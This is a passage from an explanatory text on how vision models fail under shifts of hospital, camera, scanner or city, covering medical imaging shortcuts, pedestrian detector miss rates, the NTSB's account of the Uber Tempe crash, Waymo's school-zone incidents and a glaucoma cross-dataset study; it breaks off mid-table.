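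Another test looks inside the model. Researchers freeze the disease network, take the features that feed its last layer and train a new classifier to predict the site from them, as Bouaziz and colleagues did with folders. If the classifier succeeds, the features encode the site, but the model may not use it. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

If a change of hospital alters each feature hᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ. This sum can be zero even when the individual changes are large enough for another classifier to detect.

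Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that a network's features can predict an attribute even if the network never learned to use it in diagnosis. They studied race and sex, but the reasoning applies equally to hospitals. Features from a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays predicted patients' race with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, although that network had never seen an X-ray and so could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Features from a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Similarly, when device and disease were uncorrelated in the photoacoustic classifiers' training data, the early layers still encoded the device, with little apparent effect on the diagnosis.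 Failure to predict the attribute is more informative, provided the new classifier had enough data, because the diagnostic network's last layer cannot use information that its features lack.

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) tests for shortcuts by varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute. The researchers add a second output that predicts the attribute and train several models that encode it to different degrees. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the model probably relies on the attribute. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), such tests show that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always cause unfair predictions. The results are harder to interpret for an attribute like age, which can be a legitimate part of a diagnosis.

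Masking or swapping parts of an image tests more directly whether a model uses them, since any change in the prediction must come from the edit. But an edit tests only the chosen region. When most regions of an X-ray identify the hospital, covering the marker leaves the other traces in place. Keeping only the lungs also leaves traces, because the scanner affects how lung texture appears. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier system, by Bassi and Attux, that isolated the lungs before detecting COVID-19 and still showed signs of database bias. Heat maps of the regions that most affect a prediction are also ambiguous, because a bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or scanner noise.

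Masking part of an image can also draw a network's focus to the mask. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a component of a pretrained network that, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, focused on the corner where text often appears. When they covered the corner with a flat grey square, the component focused on it even more, apparently because of the contrast. Filling the corner with texture copied from its surroundings worked better. When they switched the component off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, only 5% of the predictions changed, about as often on images where the component had focused on the corner as on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe that other components carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text had little influence on the diagnosis.

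Researchers who already suspect a particular shortcut can build a test set in which it predicts the wrong answer. Kina and Petersen did this for collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. In their training images, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with one quarter of the others. The resulting network scored an AUROC of 0.995 when every sick patient in the test had a drain and no healthy one did. When only the healthy patients had drains, it scored 0.226, much worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73, so the network had also learned some real signs of the disease. The test set had only 100 images, but the gap between 0.995 and 0.226 is far too large to be due to chance.

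A test like this requires someone to think of the drain and label it in every image. Zech and colleagues learned why Mount Sinai's two departments were so easy to tell apart only when they looked through the X-rays. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with black and white reversed.

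## Pedestrian detection away from the training streets

In a car, a vision model passes its output to other software that decides whether to brake. A pedestrian may be hurt because the detector misses them, or because a later step mishandles someone the sensors picked up. Better training images mainly help with the first problem.

### From image to braking

A detector starts with candidate regions, parts of the image that might contain an object. Many detectors generate these from anchors, which are template boxes of preset sizes and shapes at regular positions across the image. If the anchors suit upright adults, a small child or someone bending over may not fit any of them well. The network gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for the class "pedestrian", and the software discards candidates that score below a threshold.

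The share of pedestrians a detector misses depends heavily on the score threshold for counting a detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities. One of them, F2DNet, missed 11.4% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 39.5% at 0.75. Bad light or an unusual pose can therefore cause a detector to miss a person by lowering their score below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these people but also produce more false alarms, which are dangerous if they make a car brake hard for something like a shadow.

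Several boxes usually remain around the same person, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and removes others that overlap it too much. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This step can remove a correct box when two people stand close together. Suppose their boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and are offset horizontally by 10 pixels. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software removes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate and misses that person.

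Researchers normally count a detection as correct only if its box and the annotated box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. If the annotation covers a pedestrian's whole body and a parked car hides the lower 55%, a box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.45. The detection counts as a miss, although it would justify braking.

Tracking links detections from frame to frame and estimates each person's speed and direction. It can bridge a miss in a single frame, but misses tend to come in runs because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a person in 20% of frames would miss all ten frames in a ten-frame sequence only about once in 10 million sequences.

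Other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, help less with detecting pedestrians than cars. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in three driving datasets, 11% to 15% of pedestrians registered on the camera but not on the lidar, compared with 4% to 5% of cars.

Finally, the software predicts where each tracked object will go and plans the car's speed and steering around those paths. An error at this stage can endanger a person even if every earlier step worked.

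### Testing detectors on other cities' streets

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, measured how well detectors transfer between two datasets, Caltech and CityPersons. Caltech comes from 10 hours of video from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons comes from 27 cities in and around Germany. The test covered people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. They scored detectors by their miss rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale over thresholds that give between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

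Some of the detectors had features designed specifically for pedestrians. Others were general object detectors, trained on the same pedestrian data but without those features. The table gives miss rates for five of them.

| Detector | Design | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
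|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | Pedestrian | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

BGCNet had the lowest miss rate whenever training and test images came from the same dataset, but Cascade R-CNN had the lowest when they came from different datasets. As with the landmine detectors, testing on held-out images from the training dataset would have led to choosing the model that did worse on other datasets.

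Hasan and colleagues blame designs tuned to the popular benchmarks, such as anchors that match the people in one dataset. Their one fairly direct test compared an older version of Faster R-CNN with and without pedestrian-specific changes. In tests on Caltech, the changes lowered the miss rate from 12.2% to 8.7% when the detector had trained on Caltech, but raised it from 17.6% to 21.1% when it had trained on CityPersons. This supports their explanation. But when the detector trained on Caltech and was tested on CityPersons, the same changes lowered the miss rate from 52.4% to 46.9%.

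Part of Cascade R-CNN's advantage also came from a newer network for extracting image features. When the researchers gave CSP the same network, its miss rate on Caltech after training on CityPersons fell from 12.1% to 10.1%, much closer to Cascade R-CNN's 8.8%. General detectors did transfer better in these tests, but their design accounts for only part of the gap in the table.

The training data made a bigger difference. Every detector trained on Caltech missed more than a third of the people in CityPersons. Caltech has about 43,000 images but only 1,273 different people, because the same people appear in successive video frames. CityPersons has 19,238 different people in 2,975 training images.

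A detector can miss many more people even on streets that look much like those it was trained on. EuroCity Persons, a larger dataset from 31 European cities, closely resembles CityPersons in camera position, image resolution and location. Cascade R-CNN missed 17.4% of people in EuroCity Persons when trained on CityPersons and 6.9% when trained on EuroCity Persons. Among people 50 to 75 pixels tall, the figures were 40.5% and 12.6%. The detector trained on EuroCity Persons, however, missed 10.9% of people in CityPersons, slightly fewer than the one trained on CityPersons.

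However, training on more people did not always help. CrowdHuman, a collection of web images, has about 340,000 people, many in scenes a driver would not see. A Cascade R-CNN trained on CrowdHuman missed 15.1% of people in CityPersons, while one trained on CityPersons missed 11.2%.

In a follow-up paper, *Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) replaced Cascade R-CNN's feature network with a transformer, a newer kind of network. The miss rate fell from 11.2% to 9.2% when the detector was trained and tested on CityPersons, but rose from 36.5% to 41.9% when it was trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. The researchers suggest that engineers had spent less time tuning transformers, so the result may not hold for later ones.

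*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) trained a YOLOv7 detector on KITTI, a German driving dataset, and tested it on BDD100K, an American one with many night scenes. Its mean average precision was 11.1%, about 56 points below the result for training and testing on the same dataset. A detector trained on BDD100K reached 64.1% on KITTI, so transfer worked much better in one direction than the other, as it did with Caltech and CityPersons. The two training sets differed in size, which may explain part of the gap.

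The same pattern occurs in infrared images. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces an infrared dataset for driver assistance, reports that models trained on the much larger LLVIP dataset did poorly on other datasets. LLVIP's images come from surveillance cameras, which are mounted higher than any car camera and film people from above.

Some apparent misses in these tests may be differences in labeling. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets differ in their categories as well as their images, and that an ordinary cross-dataset score mixes the two effects. Because of the difference in categories, called concept shift, a detector trained on a dataset that labels cyclists "rider" will seem to miss people when tested on one that labels cyclists "person".

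### Which pedestrians detectors miss

An average miss rate can hide large differences between groups of people, most clearly between children and adults. Brandão (2019) studied mostly older detectors with hand-designed features. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues' summary of that study, the detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight neural detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled people's apparent age and gender, and a third person helped settle disagreements. On average the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight missed more children than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

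The ratio of children's to adults' miss rates varied widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults, a rate about five times as high for children, while CSP missed 50.4% of children and 37.7% of adults. Cascade R-CNN was safer for both groups, but its low miss rate for adults would be a poor guide to its performance near a school.

Li and colleagues suggest that size is the main reason detectors miss children more often than adults, since children tend to have smaller bounding boxes, as do missed pedestrians in general. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.65-metre adult at 30 metres. If a detector needs people to be at least that tall in the image, the car must get 10 metres closer to detect the child, which takes about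 three quarters of a second at 30 mph. The test images also contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. If children are equally rare in training data, that could add to the gap. Comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two causes.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested two general detectors on one dataset and, according to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. Press reports about an early version of the study by Li and colleagues described a larger gap, with detectors missing people with dark skin about 7.5 percentage points more often. The later version instead gives average miss rates of 29.7% for people with dark skin and 30.2% for people with light skin, a difference of 0.44 points that is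 not statistically significant. Three of the four general detectors missed significantly more people with light skin, by 2.2 to 3.9 points.

These results do not rule out a skin-tone gap in other detectors or places. They come from one American dataset that includes 789 labelled people with dark skin, because the European datasets had too few to compare. Miss rates differed far more between detectors than between skin-tone groups. On those images, the four general detectors missed 3% to 8% of people in each group, while the four pedestrian-specific ones missed 43% to 65%. This fits the earlier finding that general detectors transfer better, although the models' training data and thresholds probably differed too.

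The detectors in the same study missed more pedestrians at night than by day. They missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night, when six of the eight detectors had a significant gender gap. For children, the average miss rate rose from 41.3% to 63.2%. The exact night figure is uncertain because the night images contain only about 70 labelled children, but even the best detectors missed a third of them.

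Pose and occlusion also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used 194,909 pedestrians with annotated joints, such as ankles and elbows, and compared miss rates when each joint was visible and when it was hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Parked cars often hide the lower body of a person standing behind them. These figures do not isolate the effect of one joint, since an obstacle that hides an ankle usually hides a knee as well.

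Detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing the car (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3 points). People crossing the road usually appear from the side. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms. All these gaps remained in people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't fully explain them.

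Rarity cannot explain all of the detectors' misses. Three quarters of the people in the dataset had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. If the training images had similar proportions, the detectors did worse on the pose they had seen more often. One possible reason is that a straight, narrow figure is easier to confuse with a pole or a tree trunk.

Further training on pedestrian images can also narrow one gap while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, on CityPersons. At the same threshold, its gap between people with legs together and people with legs apart fell from 11.4 to 5.4 points, but its gap between side and front views grew from 0.3 to 4.0 points. Such gaps can also persist when a detector trains on its own predictions, because the people it missed are treated as background.

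### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

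The case resembles Saenko's example of a detector that fails on jaywalkers, but here radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The software then kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
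| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to gather new tracking data, the software also assumed a goal typical of that kind of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. Neither prediction allowed for her walking across the road, which she was doing the whole time.

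The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but if that was not enough to prevent a collision, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

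The software could have prevented the collision by braking earlier, even within its own limits. It could increase deceleration by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Stopping from 45 mph this way takes about 42 metres. The car was still about 48 metres away when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

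The problem probably went beyond missing training images. The labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. The street wasn't new either, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. More training examples of people pushing bicycles might have kept the label steady at "pedestrian", which might have produced the right prediction. But synthetic pictures of jaywalkers would not have changed the rules that discarded her earlier positions or delayed the brakes.

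Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a later version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

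There were also failures outside Uber's perception and planning software. Whenever Uber's system took control, it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was looking down for most of the last 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

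### Waymo's collision and the school buses

On January 23, 2026, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a 9-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. These details are preliminary and come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

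According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the Waymo car detected them as soon as they began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. These are Waymo's own claims, but if they are right, the detector did not miss the child, and no detector could have found them in an image while the SUV hid them completely.

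The car's speed before the child appeared may matter more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars should behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. NHTSA (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area, all reasons to expect a child to step out.

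A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference. At constant deceleration, the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at just under 16 mph would stop in that distance, because 16² is 256. This calculation ignores the child's movement, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on a planning decision made before there is anyone to detect.

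Waymo's trouble with school buses also appears to have begun in planning. Its cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, this could happen when a car had already yielded to a bus. The car had recognised the bus in such a case, but the software might then determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on to avoid blocking it.

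Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the Austin school district told Blad that violations had continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The recall filing explains only the earlier incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later ones, which could lie in planning, recognising the buses' signals or something else.

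## New cameras and scanners

Driving datasets from different cities usually differ in their cameras as well as their streets, so a detector's drop in accuracy on a new dataset does not show how much the camera contributed. A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of the camera or scanner.

### From light to pixels

A digital camera has a lens, a sensor and an image signal processor, which turns the sensor's readings into a viewable picture, as *ILLRAW* (2026) describes. Each can change the pixels while the scene stays the same.

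A lens spreads the light from each point in the scene over a small patch of the sensor. Coma makes the patch look like a comet, while astigmatism stretches it in one direction. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) found that the accuracy of image classifiers varied strongly with the kind of aberration. A classifier's performance under simple disk-shaped blur only weakly predicted its performance with a real lens.

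The lens and the sensor's resolution also affect how large things appear in the image. A pedestrian's height in the image is proportional to f, the focal length in pixels. A sensor with half as many pixels in each direction halves f, so a pedestrian who was 80 pixels tall would be 40 pixels tall.

Each sensor pixel collects electrons in proportion to the light that reaches it through a coloured filter. Filters differ between manufacturers, so the same red coat gives different readings. The electron count also varies randomly by about the square root of its average. This variation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons and about 10% for one that collects 100, so a sensor with smaller pixels, which collect less light, produces grainier images in the dark. Raising the ISO setting amplifies both the signal and this noise.

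*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images, taken with a real camera under different settings and lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the shutter times ranged from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second and the apertures from f/5 to f/16. Light is proportional to the shutter time and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number, so the brightest setting admitted about 2,560 times as much light as the darkest. Standard digital augmentation, which randomly alters training images, did not cover the shifts in these photographs. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) points out that engineers designed automatic exposure for human viewers, so it is not necessarily the best choice for a model.

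The image signal processor fills in the colours each pixel did not record, balances the colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that errors and lost information can accumulate over these steps. Even one setting can matter, such as the exponent in gamma correction, which brightens dark areas by raising each reading to a power below 1. A reading at 10% of the maximum becomes 90 out of 255 with an exponent of 1/2.2, but 71 with 1/1.8.

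Engineers can also train a network to do this processing, but it may suit only one sensor. *UniISP* (2026) trained one on Sony images and used it on Nikon images taken in low light. A detector using its output reached a mean average precision of 32.1%, 2.1 points lower than with unprocessed Nikon images. A version trained on Nikon images did best.

The camera's height matters too. On a flat road, a point at distance d appears fh/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the camera's height. Suppose a model has learned to judge distance from this offset with a camera 1.6 metres above the road. If engineers mount the same camera at 1.1 metres, a car 20 metres away will have the offset that previously corresponded to 29 metres. The car's apparent size still fits 20 metres, so the two cues conflict.

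### Why a network can react to changes people overlook

Human vision adjusts for much of the variation in brightness and colour, but a network receives only pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a network computes weighted sums of such values. If the weights are equal in size and a new camera shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the sum, the shifts add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and would typically move the sum only about 1/388 as far. Real camera changes are only partly aligned with the weights, but because they are systematic, they can have more effect than their size suggests.

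Training can also make a network sensitive to the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 pretrained networks that turn images into features. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the features to search for the matching photograph. With the same network, search accuracy could be nearly perfect when the non-matching photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but below 85% when they came from the same type. Shared camera traces made the wrong photographs look more similar to the query.

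Vision-language models were the most sensitive. In later work on compression, Stojnić and colleagues found that networks pick up traces of compression in their early layers. An ordinary network partly discards these traces in deeper layers, but a network keeps them if it was trained on images whose compression strongly predicted the object. Adding random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to training greatly reduced the sensitivity and raised one network's accuracy on sketches of objects from 26.4% to 30.0%.

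### The same traffic from two vehicles

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, isolated the effect of camera position with a benchmark called CamShift. They used a driving simulator to record the same traffic at the same moments through two sets of six cameras. One set was placed as on a typical SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The lenses, resolution, weather and streets were identical.

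The researchers trained six detectors to locate objects in three dimensions. The table gives each detector's mean average precision on the subcompact's images for each set of training images.

| Detector | Subcompact images | SUV images | SUV images re-rendered for the subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1% | 29.7% | 43.1% |
| PETR | 43.6% | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7% | 17.3% | 44.8% |
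| BEVDet | 41.9% | 29.4% | 29.5% |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6% | 48.8% | 50.6% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |

Training on the SUV's images lowered the detectors' scores by 18.5 points on average. The drop was similar when the training and test vehicles were swapped, so the lower cameras' poorer view does not by itself explain it. The average position error also rose by 0.34 metres.

The two BEVFormer versions lost the least performance. They divide the ground into a fixed grid, use the known camera positions to find where each grid point appears in the images, and read the features there. BEVDet starts from the images instead, estimating the depth of their features and placing them on a map of the ground. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR start with guesses about where objects are and refine them in several steps. Embacher and colleagues think these refinement steps overfit to the training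 cameras. The results fit this explanation, but the detectors also differed in other ways. For example, PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet received lower-resolution images than the others.

Embacher and colleagues used neural rendering to repair the loss. They trained a model of each scene's three-dimensional structure on the SUV's images, then generated what the subcompact's cameras would have seen. The method required no driving with the new cameras, but it did need labelled boxes around the moving objects. Training the detectors on the generated images recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points on average, though StreamPETR regained 27.5 points and BEVDet only 0.1.

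BEVDet's result probably reflects the quality of the generated images. When Embacher and colleagues re-rendered the SUV's views from the same camera positions, training on those images reduced BEVDet's precision on the original SUV images from 44.2% to 24.6%. The other detectors lost only 4 to 6 points in the same test. Rendering artefacts therefore seem to have lowered BEVDet's precision about as much as the camera move did. The artefacts would also explain why the BEVFormer versions gained little, since those versions had only 8 to 10 points to recover.

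### Combining cameras with lidar and radar

A second sensor, such as lidar, does not necessarily protect a detector from a change in the camera. Many systems place features from each sensor on a shared map of the ground before detecting objects. This requires the exact position and angle of each sensor relative to the others. If the camera's assumed direction is wrong by one degree, its features for a car 50 metres away land almost 0.9 metres from where the lidar places the car.

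*Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) reports that BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, misjudged the direction objects were facing by an average of 1.02 radians (about 59 degrees) on real data with imperfect calibration. Its overall detection score was 0.573, compared with 0.742 for a different detector that used lidar alone. On simulated data, BEVFusion scored 0.900 and the lidar detector 0.916. The real and simulated datasets differ in more than calibration, so calibration may not fully explain BEVFusion's lower score on real data. A fusion method designed to handle the geometry better scored 0.751 on the real data, slightly above the lidar detector.

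In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how changes in the image spread through detectors that combine a camera with radar. They altered the strength of coarse and fine patterns in the images, which affects contrast and texture, but left the radar data untouched. The combined features still shifted substantially, so the radar data did not stabilise them.

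The researchers then trained detectors to tolerate these shifts and tested them across two datasets. Three ordinary detectors had scored 13 to 22 points lower in mean average precision than versions trained on the target dataset. The new training closed between a quarter and two fifths of that gap without any target images. Adding labelled images from a fifth of the target's training set gave about the same improvement. The two datasets also differ in their roads and traffic, so sensor differences do not explain the whole gap.

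### A second retinal scanner

In an earlier study, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) corrected for a change of scanning device by retraining only part of their system. The system read optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light, and recommended one of four levels of referral, from urgent treatment to observation only.

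The system used two networks in sequence. A segmentation network labelled each point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, fluid or an imaging artefact. A referral network then used only this map to recommend what to do. The segmentation network trained on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues on about three slices each. The referral network trained on maps from 14,884 scans with known clinical outcomes.

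De Fauw and colleagues' system gave the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on the original type of device, but for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned on another manufacturer's device. The segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar patterns as extra retinal layers. The team retrained that network on the original scans plus 152 outlined scans from the new device, and left the referral network unchanged. The error rate on the new device fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

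The repair worked because the new device changed how tissue looked in the scans, but not what a given arrangement of tissues meant for the patient. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London routinely used both devices, so the referral rules were the same and the team could reuse everything the referral network had learned from nearly 15,000 scans. A hospital with different referral rules would have needed to change the referral network instead.

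On the original device, the two-network design was as accurate as a single network that went straight from scan to referral, with an error of 5.5% for both. That comparison does not measure how well the single network would have adapted to a new device. The two-network design discards anything the tissue map does not record, which could matter for diseases that appear as subtle changes in texture.

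The original system had a lower error rate on a third manufacturer's device, where it was wrong on 16.4% of 61 scans. Retraining the segmentation network with six outlined scans lowered this to 9.8%. The difference is only four scans, so it is weak evidence that six examples are enough.

### Glaucoma detection across datasets

In most clinical comparisons, other things change along with the device. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested five standard networks on photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers trained each network three times on each of three public datasets, then tested it on held-out images from the same dataset and on the other two. The table gives the mean AUROC over all five networks.

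| Trained on | Tested on ACRIMA | Tested on ORIGA | Tested on RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

The mean score was 0.913 within a dataset and 0.702 across datasets. Every network's score dropped by at least 0.179, and the study found no reliable difference between the networks. ACRIMA's near-perfect score exaggerates the average drop, but the drop was still 0.133 between ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL alone. Some of the drop may also come from inflated scores within each dataset, because photographs of a patient's two eyes could be split between training and test images.

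The decision thresholds also transferred badly. Within a dataset, the networks had an average sensitivity of 0.831 and an average specificity of 0.870. On a different dataset, sensitivity was 0.726 and specificity only 0.506. Networks trained on ACRIMA flagged more than 80% of the healthy eyes in RIM-ONE DL. This was partly because most of these networks had separated healthy from diseased eyes perfectly in ACRIMA's validation images, so many thresholds worked equally well there and the choice among them was nearly arbitrary.

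Rahman and colleagues then reset each threshold using labels for 10% of the target images. Specificity rose to 0.670, but sensitivity fell to 0.609. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.616 to 0.639, a gain that could be due to chance, and labelling 30% of the images raised it only to 0.645. A new threshold cannot improve how the network ranks patients. If 3.5% of the people screened had glaucoma, only about 6% of those flagged at the new thresholds would have it. The method weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, so a screening programme would probably choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

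Training on two datasets together did not help on average. The mean AUROC on the third dataset was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on only one. Pooling scored 0.034 higher than the worse of the two single sources and 0.048 lower than the better one. It may still be reasonable for a hospital that cannot tell in advance which source will suit it. Each pool had only two sources, so the result is weak evidence about training on dozens of sites.

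Correcting the colours worked better. The most successful correction, LAB reference normalisation, separates an image into one channel for lightness and two for colour. It then adjusts each value x in a channel using the image's own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

x′ = μ_ref + σ_ref × (x − μ)/σ

The reference values μ_ref and σ_ref are averages from the source dataset. If a new camera changes every x in a channel to ax + b, where a is positive, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The a and b cancel, so x′ does not change. The correction cannot undo blur or a different crop, and it would also remove part of the signal from a disease that changed the overall colour of the eye.

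The study compared this with three other corrections and with strong colour augmentation, which randomly varies the colours of the training images. The table gives mean results across datasets, using thresholds from the source data.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
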